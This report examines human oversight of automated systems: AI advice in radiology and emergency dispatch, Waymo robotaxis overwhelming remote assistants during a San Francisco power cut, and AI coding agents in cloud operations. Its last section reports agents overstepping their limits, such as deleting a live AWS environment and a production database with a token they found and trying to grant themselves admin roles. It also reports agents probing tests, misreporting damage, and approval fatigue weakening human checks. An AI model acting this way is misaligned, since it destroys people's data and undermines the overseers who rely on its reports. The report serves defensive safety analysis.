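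Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists a set of mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%. Training doesn't fully prevent such errors either. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, physicians who had taken a course on AI diagnosed written cases with a language model's advice. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no errors added.

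There is less evidence from control rooms, and it is mixed. Joseph Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested an AI adviser in a simulated process control room in 2024. It improved people's performance and reduced their workload, but those who relied on it too heavily could lose track of the process. In a study published in 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear simulator. They expected a similar trade-off, with more automation helping in routine work and doing harm when it failed, but they did not find it.

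A company can't take a percentage from a mammography study and use it in a hazard analysis for a control room, because the size of the bias depends on how often the advice is right and how easily people can check it. The Copenhagen alerts were mostly wrong, and dispatchers largely ignored them. A tool that is nearly always right would instead push people towards the grid operator's habit of clicking "OK".

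### Whether the pair beats the better partner

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people without it, by about 0.64 standard deviations. But on average the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Pairs tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and lose when the AI was. Losses were typical of tasks that involve choosing between options, as most of a dispatcher's decisions do.

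In the Swedish trial, dispatchers were right in 62.5% of situations when working alone and 68.3% when using the tool. Spangler and colleagues estimated afterwards that following the tool every time would have raised this to 72.2%. Dispatchers overruled the tool in 19% of situations, and in those its choice would have been right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

To do better than either the tool or a dispatcher working alone, a dispatcher using the tool has to know when it is likely to be wrong. The Swedish screen used colour to show how confident the model was. The model's choice would have been correct in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, yet dispatchers followed it almost equally often, 82% of the time when confidence was high and 80% when it was low.

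It would be risky for the dispatcher to follow every AI alert without question, because vital signs are an imperfect measure of need, and a nurse who has spoken to the patient may know something that the vital signs don't capture.

Averages also leave out the main reason for keeping a person in a safety role, which is to prevent rare disasters. An operator who slightly lowers the average score by rejecting good advice is still worth having if they also stop the one plan that would black out a city. A test with only ordinary cases can't show whether they would stop it.

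### False assurance and misplaced blame

Emergency services are adopting these tools ahead of the research. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of US emergency call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 professionals surveyed thought it should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. But translation is not routine when a caller is describing how somebody is breathing, because an error would affect the recognition task as much as a false alert would.

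*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) describes software from Corti, the Danish company behind the AI in the Copenhagen research. Since December 2023 it has prompted Seattle dispatchers to transfer callers with apparently minor problems to a nurse line in Texas. A wrong prompt can delay help, unlike the Copenhagen alert, which could only add it. Ambulances that the nurses order are exempt from the city's time standards, and the city does not track how long those patients wait. In 2022, before the prompts began, a woman waited more than ten hours after a transfer and was later found dead.

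As its main assurance, the fire department says the dispatcher has "the ultimate authority", and it does not penalise dispatchers who ignore a prompt. But transfers to the nurse line rose by 32%, so the prompts may well affect decisions. In May 2026 the department had no figures to share on whether callers were better or worse off. *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, by Beekman, reports a council hearing at which officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program. A council member praised the department for keeping humans in the loop.

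Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, criticised this kind of assurance in 2022 after surveying 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools. He proposed that before an agency adopts a tool, it should show that the tool is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, then submit this evidence to public review.

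Seattle had an early chance to do something similar. In 2019, a city technology officer warned that AI on medical calls could be biased and recommended planning to share details with the public, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the warning about accents, disabilities and race went unaddressed, and that experts now want the city to suspend the tool until it completes a public evaluation.

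The anthropologist Madeleine Elish is more concerned with what happens after an accident. In a 2019 paper, she introduced the term *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, even if they had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

This could easily happen with the Copenhagen alerts. The software logged each alert and whether the dispatcher heeded it. If a dispatcher ignored a correct alert and the patient died, an investigator would see in the log that the dispatcher had dismissed the warning. The log for that call would not show the many false alerts that had made the dispatcher sceptical, or that the managers had never decided how many false responses they would accept.

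### What makes oversight work

Defenders of human oversight reply that bad arrangements cause these failures. In a 2024 paper, Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own conduct and the right intentions. In a control room, this means having authority, time, training and information that doesn't depend on the AI. Lee and colleagues likewise want dispatchers to keep the final decision and be trained against automation bias. They also want a fallback for when the AI fails and a record of its advice and of each override.

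By this standard, Copenhagen's dispatchers had authority but too little training, and only a moment to weigh each alert. They could get good further information by asking the caller to look again at the patient's chest, or by watching on video where a link was available. Seattle's dispatchers also have authority, but they cannot tell which prompts were wrong if they never learn what happened to the callers who were transferred.

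The reply is persuasive about what oversight needs, but it doesn't show that any particular arrangement meets those needs. A list of conditions can become another source of unfounded assurance if nobody checks that they are met. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, but a company still has to find out whether its own operators can provide it. Green and the defenders of oversight largely agree here, since both want evidence from the people who will do the job.

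The company therefore has to test the person and the AI together, on the real task. For a cardiac arrest alert, the requirements might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

> *Joint performance.* In simulated calls, dispatchers with the tool recognise at least five percentage points more of all cardiac arrests than dispatchers without it, and they start coaching callers sooner. Among the arrests the tool misses, they recognise at most two percentage points fewer than dispatchers without it.

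> Each alert specifies one thing to check, such as whether the patient's chest is rising. Dispatchers complete the check within ten seconds in at least nine out of ten calls.

> *Status.* If the tool stops listening, the screen shows this within five seconds.

The test calls should include callers with strong accents, callers who wrongly report normal breathing, and enough emergencies other than cardiac arrest to make false alerts as common as they are in real dispatch work. The results have to cover every cardiac arrest, because counting only those the tool flags would leave out the harm that can occur when the tool gives no alert.

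A live trial would be more convincing, but it would be slow. To show reliably that recognition had risen from 77.5% to 82.5%, a service would need about 1,000 cardiac arrests in each group. That would take almost two and a half years at the rate arrests occurred in the calls the Copenhagen model processed, so several services would have to pool their calls. A simulator can test the rare failures sooner, although dispatchers may behave differently when they know the emergency isn't real.

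Seattle could learn more from its ordinary calls by hiding the prompts on a random half of them, as Copenhagen did with its alerts. For every call on which the software generated a prompt, whether or not the dispatcher saw it, the city would need to record how long the patient waited for an ambulance and whether anyone called back after the patient got worse.

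## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut: too many requests for help at once

A robotaxi company's remote staff respond to requests for help from a whole fleet of driverless cars, and they can respond quickly only if few requests arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to send requests within the same hour. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for a response while traffic backed up behind them.

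### The evening of 20 December

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it can go.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counts 829 cars that were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble crossing junctions where the traffic lights were out. At about 5 PM, around nightfall, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and answers took longer. The cars wait until somebody answers, so some stayed where they were. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM.

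The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The filing also records 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. One car could stop several times, and some stops were due to congestion or other causes, so this figure is not the number of stranded cars, as some accounts reported. In more than 96% of the stops, the car then drove on by itself.

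In the remaining cases, somebody had to fetch the car. There were at least 63 of these, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA) in its summary of a city hearing in March 2026. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked fire crews on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

City staff also struggled to reach the company. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars.

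### Answering a car's question

A remote *driver* steers and brakes a car over a video link, while a remote *assistant* answers a question or suggests a path and the car's software decides whether and how to follow the advice. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which of these jobs their staff do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its assistants cannot drive the trucks. Tesla lets its staff drive a robotaxi at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

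Remote assistance is safer than remote driving in one respect. Remote driving is unsafe when video arrives late, whereas an assistant can take several seconds to answer because the car's software still has to avoid collisions in the meantime. However, the car can still block a street while it waits.

The assistant's task has four steps, and a surge of requests affects each of them differently:

| Step | On an ordinary day | In a surge |
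|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | Software passes it to a free assistant trained for that kind of question | Nobody is free, and the car waits in its lane |
| Understand the scene | The assistant looks at what the car's sensors show | The assistant hurries, or the scene has changed since the car asked |
| Answer | The assistant confirms that the car can go, or suggests a path | A wrong answer sends the car into danger, or the car rejects the advice and stays put |
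| Confirm the result | The assistant sees the car set off and takes another request | The car stops again 20 metres on and rejoins the queue |

Remote assistants can also give wrong answers when there is no surge in requests. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car's software can reject bad advice, but that did not prevent the car from passing the bus.

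Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an assistant answers, so on most days the assistant is a backup. During the power cut, some cars waited at dark signals for an assistant's confirmation. The assistant was then a human in the loop, and traffic depended on how quickly they replied.

### How many people the questions occupy

The number of staff busy with requests equals the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars in a city, and each sends one request every ten hours. That makes 100 requests an hour. If each takes a minute, they keep about 1.7 people busy (100 × 1/60). Five people on duty could answer about 97% of the requests immediately, provided the requests arrive at random.

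When the power fails, each car reaches a dark traffic signal and requests confirmation every ten minutes. The company receives 6,000 requests an hour, which keep 100 people busy.

A review of one car would miss this hazard, because a car that cautiously requests help every ten minutes and gets an answer a minute later looks well designed. On an ordinary day, one car meets a badly parked lorry and another a closed road, and these unrelated problems add up to a fairly steady workload. A power cut gives every car the same problem at once, and the requests use up the human oversight of the whole fleet, much as a shared fault in the chemical plant could defeat several layers of protection.

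Suppose the company has 70 assistants on duty, roughly the number that Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives for its entire fleet of 3,000 cars. They can answer 70 requests a minute while 100 come in, so the queue at first grows by 30 cars a minute. Because waiting cars don't reach new signals, the queue levels off at about 300 cars, each waiting more than four minutes.

If the jam then makes the blocked junctions harder to interpret, so that the people trying to clear it need two minutes for each answer, the queue levels off at about 650 cars and the wait at nearly 19 minutes.

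Nobody outside Waymo can do this calculation for 20 December, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help. The 7,000 crossings allow a rough estimate. One-minute requests from every crossing would have occupied about 20 people if spread evenly over the six hours from noon, and nearly 120 if they had all come in the last of those hours.

A shortage of staff may therefore not have been the only cause. Soon after the event, Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. To find out, a regulator would need to know how many requests arrived per minute, how long each one took and how many assistants were qualified to answer.

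### Requirements for the whole fleet

The first requirement is that a vehicle has a safe default when no one answers its request for help, because extra staff are useless if the power cut also takes down the mobile network. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe without an answer, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars can pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. But a car waiting in a long queue for help is still connected, so that default may never start. Smith argues that pausing in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, shouldn't count as a safe fallback.

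> *Default.* The car requests help before it enters a junction. If no answer comes within 20 seconds, it treats the junction as a four-way stop, provided the company has shown that the car can do this safely without help. Otherwise it leaves the traffic lane. It never waits inside the junction.

Engineers can test this on a closed track by cutting the connection in some trials and delaying the answer in others. The company also has to check that there is enough kerb space for 300 cars to pull over.

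The next step is to limit the fleet. If each car sends one request every ten minutes, 700 cars would keep all 70 assistants busy. To leave a fifth of the assistants' time free for uneven demand, the company can have at most 560 cars in the area, so it has to withdraw 440.

An operator also has to withdraw its cars early, because they must cross the same dark junctions to return to their depots. Waymo began recalling some cars at about 3 PM, after its own facilities lost power. It kept the service running at that point because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, and because the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it reduces the number of available cars when its remote staff are overloaded. In a power cut, the number of dark traffic signals gives an earlier warning than the length of the queue for remote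 help.

> *Fleet limit.* Once ten cars have reported dark traffic signals in a district, the company stops new trips there within five minutes. It then reduces the fleet until requests for help would occupy no more than 80% of the assistants on duty.

The company also needs rules for which car gets an answer first. Smith noticed in the images from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars stand nose to tail, answering the last one first does not help, even if it has waited longest. Waymo told the hearing that it has since created a kind of triage system. It also said that the surge had delayed its answers on the first responder hotline, so the event that stopped the cars also kept the city from reporting them.

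> *Priority.* Assistants first help cars that block an emergency vehicle, then cars inside a junction, then the car at the head of each line. The hotline has its own staff, who do not answer requests from cars.

Staffing for the worst shared event is expensive, because the imagined company would need more than 100 assistants, nearly all of them idle on an ordinary day. It could instead train other employees to answer the one simple question that cars send during a power cut, and call them in when needed. Waymo's centres in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines can take over from one another if one fails, but this adds no capacity when all the cars send requests at once.

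Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to expand its workforce in emergencies. He also questioned its reliance on staff in the Philippines. Those staff may know San Francisco less well, but an earthquake in the city would not stop them from working.

Only a drill can show whether these arrangements work together. Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of self-driving cars, proposed mock disasters with city officials taking part, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A drill on computers could use the real assistants and dispatchers without blocking any streets:

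> Once a year, the company and the city run a drill that simulates the loss of a third of the traffic lights during the evening peak, with the smallest permitted shift on duty. At least 95% of cars get an answer or leave the lane within a minute. The hotline answers every call within 30 seconds.

California has since made the hotline figure law. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also declare a zone off limits, and the company then has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its cars to leave. Cars stuck in a jam could take much longer to get out, so a drill should measure when the zone is clear.

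The rules also let the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) limit a company's fleet size and where it drives. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones.

### When a car should ask and when it should act alone

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. It now tells its cars which regions have lost power. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo product director as saying that cars in a regionwide outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase.

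Whether to drop the check depends on how often the cars make mistakes without it. Suppose a car acting alone would make a dangerous mistake at one dark junction in 50,000, and an assistant would prevent half of these. Over 7,000 crossings, the checks would prevent 0.07 mistakes, or about one every 14 such evenings. That is a small benefit compared with three obstructed emergency responses in one evening. But if the rate were one in 500, the checks would prevent seven mistakes in an evening, and a company should take its cars off the road rather than let them cross alone.

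Waymo's overall safety record is relevant, but it can't settle the question. The company told Markey that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers did in the same areas. Few of those miles can have been driven in a blacked-out city at night. To settle it, the company would need results from dark junctions, including near misses.

Marking a region as blacked out also creates a new critical task, because someone has to update the map as power returns, usually street by street. Suppose glare stops a car from detecting a working red light in a district that is still marked as blacked out. The mark makes the car more likely to classify the signal as dark, and it may then treat the junction as a four-way stop while cross traffic has a green light. The software should still ask for help when other drivers' behaviour doesn't fit a dark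 signal.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, wants regulators to control how companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). This is reasonable even if the cars now request help less often, because the next event that affects many of them at once may cause a problem they are not prepared for. A map of dark traffic signals, for example, would not have helped in two other incidents. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power, as ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports. In November, several caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after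 robotaxis get stuck*.

Waymo can sometimes act before its cars start sending requests for help. Five days after the power cut, it paused its San Francisco service because of a flash-flood warning, as Slashdot reports, citing CNBC. A storm forecast gives a company hours to bring its cars in, but an earthquake gives no such warning, so the cars' default behavior has to work when the whole fleet is on the road and nobody is answering requests.

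## An AI coding agent in cloud operations: tasks not fixed in advance

When an engineer tells an AI coding agent to fix a fault, nobody knows in advance which steps it will take, whereas a robotaxi's engineers know which question the car will send at a dark traffic light because they programmed that question. An *agent* here is software built around a language model that picks its own steps towards a goal and carries them out, for example by editing files and running commands. In December 2025, an agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations, reportedly chose to delete a live system.

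### The interruption at AWS

The *Financial Times* reported the case in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change an AWS system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and data the system ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon confirms the interruption but blames "misconfigured access controls" rather than AI. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's 39 regions. GeekWire reports that the region is in mainland China. Amazon says the interruption was brief but does not give its length, and says no customer contacted it about the problem.

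By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, is that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon hasn't said exactly what those permissions were, or whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned off authorisation requests.

The two accounts are compatible, since the agent could have chosen the deletion and the engineer's permissions could have allowed it. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The same permissions would have allowed the deletion in those cases too, but the risk also depends on how often whoever holds them decides to delete a live system. An engineer who knows what the system is for would probably try something less drastic first.

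Amazon says it has since added numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to *production*, the live systems that customers use. The *Financial Times* reported a second outage involving AI, but Amazon denies that this one affected AWS. A spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

### A deleted database at PocketOS

A case from April 2026 is better documented because the customer, PocketOS, and its supplier, Railway, agree on most of the facts. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses and kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the incident to 24 April and identifies the agent as Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

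In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the agent was working on an unrelated problem when it decided that a deletion would help. It found a *token*, a stored credential that works like a password, on the user's machine. With one request, it deleted the volume that held the live database. Railway kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately.

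PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Its founder, quoted by The Daily WTF, said Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make the level of access obvious. The deletion made the backups appear to be gone, but Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion and also delays deleting backups.

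### Mapping the actions the agent's permissions allow

Neither Cost Explorer nor a car rental database is critical infrastructure, but critical services run on the same kind of cloud. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a power failure at a Google data centre in London in October 2026 affected banks, courts and hospitals.

Suppose the regional electricity company has a website in the cloud where customers report power cuts and fallen lines, and the control room uses the reports to send crews. The pages load slowly, so an engineer tells an agent to fix them. An ordinary task analysis would list the steps a technician takes, such as reading the logs, finding the slow query, changing the code and restarting the web server. But the engineer has given the agent only a goal, and the agent might also empty a database table, switch off a security check or rebuild the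 whole site.

The company can list the actions the agent's permissions allow, even though it can't list every plan the agent might choose. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) likewise starts by defining the permitted actions, then separates those that can be undone by a well-tested method from those that could have lasting side effects.

The analyst first lists every credential the agent can reach, including any in files on the engineer's laptop. At PocketOS, mapping the actions the token permitted would have linked it to the live database, whereas mapping the expected actions would have linked it to web domains.

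Next, the analyst groups the permitted actions by effect, because the agent can produce the same effect in many ways. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that blocking the usual delete command achieves little, since an agent can delete the same file with a line of Python. The map should therefore have one entry for "delete customer reports", covering every command and credential that could do it.

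The ability to grant permissions needs its own entry because an agent that can assign any role can effectively do anything unless a check blocks it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing. The agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and an automated check blocked it.

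The analyst must also look for actions that are harmless individually but do harm together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report and asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both approved, so nothing in the request looks wrong. The electricity company's agent could similarly disclose customer records to a contractor if it is allowed to read those records and write to the contractor's ticket system.

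Finally, the company removes the permissions the agent doesn't need, which also shortens the map. But it can restrict the agent too much. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a *sandbox*, a closed area that limits what the agent can access, was poorly suited to the work. Many sandboxes block legitimate tasks, and repeated offers to rerun those tasks outside the sandbox push users to turn it off.

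A map of permissions shows what could happen but not how often. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) gave agents full control of test systems for 12 infrastructure tasks. An AI reviewer flagged 27 of the 16,511 recorded commands, or about one in 600. Some of the flagged commands were destructive, and others were attempts to probe the test itself. At this rate, an agent that ran 200 commands a day would produce roughly one flagged command every three days.

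The agents also left work unfinished. They passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, but only 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart, and 38.9% of the checks on cleaning up afterwards. A website loading quickly again is therefore weak evidence that the agent has finished safely.

### Reversibility, reach and time to notice

For the electricity company's website, four of the permitted actions look like this:

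| Action | Can the company undo it? | Reach | Time to notice harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | No, if the agent passes on a password or personal data | The people named in the logs, and any system the password opens | Weeks, or never |
| Propose a change | Yes, by rejecting the proposal | Nobody until release | During review, or after release if the reviewer misses it |
| Restart a service | Mostly, though half-finished reports disappear | Everyone using the site | Minutes |
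| Delete an environment | Only with a backup outside the environment | All customers and the control room | Minutes for the live site, months for an archive |

Even reading logs, which seems like the safest action, can cause a leak that is as permanent as a deletion. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks involved leaked secrets such as passwords.

Whether an action can be undone is a poor guide to its risk unless we also consider how much of the system it affects. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes a security agent that may take only reversible actions by itself and must attach a script that undoes each one. The agent also tries each action on a simulated copy of the network first, because isolating one machine is reversible but could cut off the only server that the rest of the network uses to find addresses. The risk also depends on how many times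 an agent repeats an action. Anthropic describes another internal case, in which its agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs at once before an automated check flagged the commands.

The company can now set a rule for each action, with illustrative numbers:

| Action | Approval | Permission | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | None | Read-only, with passwords and personal data removed and no outside connection | Staff replace every password the agent could have seen within an hour |
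| Propose a change | A colleague who did not give the agent its task | The agent edits a copy of the code. Separate software releases it | Engineers release a faulty change to one server, and the old version is back within five minutes |
| Restart a service | None for two restarts an hour, then the engineer on call | Web servers only, one at a time | The site keeps accepting reports during a restart under storm traffic |
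| Delete an environment | Two people, using the cloud provider's records | None. The agent can only ask, and the provider keeps the data for seven days | Every three months, staff rebuild the site within four hours from a backup in a separate account |

The seven-day delay allows for weekends. If someone deleted a little-used archive on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay would end on Sunday evening, before most staff returned to work.

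### Staged release and automatic rollback

In a *staged release*, a change goes to a small share of the servers first and spreads only if they stay healthy. In an *automatic rollback*, monitoring software restores the previous version when errors pass a set limit. Both can act faster than a person, and neither requires anyone to predict what is wrong with the change.

An accident at the internet company Cloudflare in February 2026 shows what staging could prevent, although Haranas doesn't attribute it to AI. A cleanup job was meant to remove unused blocks of internet addresses, but it treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total for that service, before engineers reversed the change. The outage lasted six hours. If the job had stopped for a health check after the first 1% of the total, it would have withdrawn about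 44 blocks. Cloudflare has promised better rollback and closer monitoring for unusually widespread changes.

Staging works less well when a fault depends on unusual conditions. Microsoft blamed its global outage in November 2026 on a recent server update, a bug that overwhelmed the servers, and an unrelated capacity shortage. A trial on a few servers with spare capacity could easily miss such a combination. Staging also takes time, which security teams may not have. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that technicians are rushing to patch security flaws AI has discovered, and that some of the patches have caused outages. An urgent patch may have to move from stage to stage in minutes instead of days, so the company should decide beforehand which stages it will never skip.

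The electricity company might have 100 web servers that all use one database. It can try new code on one server, but a bad change to the database reaches all 100 at once. Restoring an earlier copy of the database can't undo actions the agent has already taken outside the system, such as texting 20,000 customers about a power cut that isn't happening. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a restored system may repeat such actions unless it keeps a separate record of them.

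Few agent designs include a rollback mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found one in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and mechanisms that undo effects on outside systems were even rarer.

When an agent's changes can be undone, the ability to undo them can replace many approvals. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still awaiting the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less often. These tests covered files on one computer, where undoing a change is much easier than in a cloud service with thousands of users.

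The monitoring that triggers a rollback has to be outside the agent's control, for the same reason that the chemical plant's alarm needed its own sensor. In 68% of the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account of what had happened.

### Approval fatigue

When an agent picks its own steps and a person must approve each one as a safeguard, the person soon starts to approve requests without reading them, which is known as *approval fatigue*. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

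Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

Asking for approval less often would help, but only up to a point. Suppose the electricity company's agent takes 200 actions a day, and a filter picks out ten that include 90% of the dangerous ones. If a reviewer who sees only those ten refuses 17% of the dangerous actions among them, the company stops about 15% of all dangerous actions and misses the other 85%. A reviewer who saw all 200 would refuse only 5% of the dangerous ones for most of the day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and similarly finds that sending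 more actions for approval can make the outcome less safe.

The information in an approval request also affects how often people approve unsafe actions. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review an agent's requests in one of four formats. People approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a short description of the next step. They approved 32.5% with the original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% with a statement of the combined consequences. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than an engineer at work.

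In the electricity company's case, the approver would learn almost nothing from a request to "delete environment 7". A better request would read, "This deletes the live site and 3,000 open reports of power cuts. The newest backup outside environment 7 is nine hours old." These facts should come from the cloud provider's own records, because the agent may be wrong about which environment is live.

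For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend making it clearer whether an action can be reversed, and letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single step. If an engineer refuses one delete command, the agent shouldn't look for another way to delete the same data.

### Reviewing the plan, the change and the permissions

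People object more often when an agent shows them a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of them probably just prefer a different solution, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. Still, a plan that includes "delete and recreate the environment" gives an engineer a fair chance to object before anything happens.

A second person reviews the finished change, but the reviewer can also hurry. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which code changes written with AI went live faster, and with fewer comments and reviews, than changes written by people alone. The reviewer of a change to the electricity company's website should at least see the results of a trial on a copy of the site, so the review doesn't depend on reading every line.

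PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) tested a stricter separation of duties on live databases. One AI model drafts a change and rehearses it on a copy. A second model reviews the change and the measurements from the rehearsal. A conventional program, the only part that can write to the database, then applies it. Models acting alone broke the databases 13 times. The separated design blocked 12 of those harmful changes and approved 99.7% of the safe ones. PostgresAI sells database tools and ran the test itself. The sample is also small, and 12 out of 13 is compatible with a true blocking rate from about 64% to nearly 100%.

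Reviewing permissions may be the best use of a colleague's time, because an engineer sets up a role for an agent perhaps once a month, while the agent may run hundreds of commands a day. Amazon's new peer review could have prevented the December interruption if a colleague had compared the engineer's role with the work and asked why the role allowed deleting a live environment. A reviewer who only checked that the engineer belonged to the right team would have missed the problem.

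### When a person's approval adds little

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check reviewed the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the testers and blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 (89.6%) and let 110 through.

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands were also harder for people to recognise. As with the chemical plant's layers of protection, multiplying the check's failure rate by the testers' would make the two together look safer than they are.

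Anthropic sells the product with the automated check. Its testers also weren't working on their own systems, and an engineer might check a command more carefully if it could take down the electricity company's website. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. Its result is a good reason to stop asking for approval of routine commands, but a much weaker reason to let an agent delete an environment without approval.

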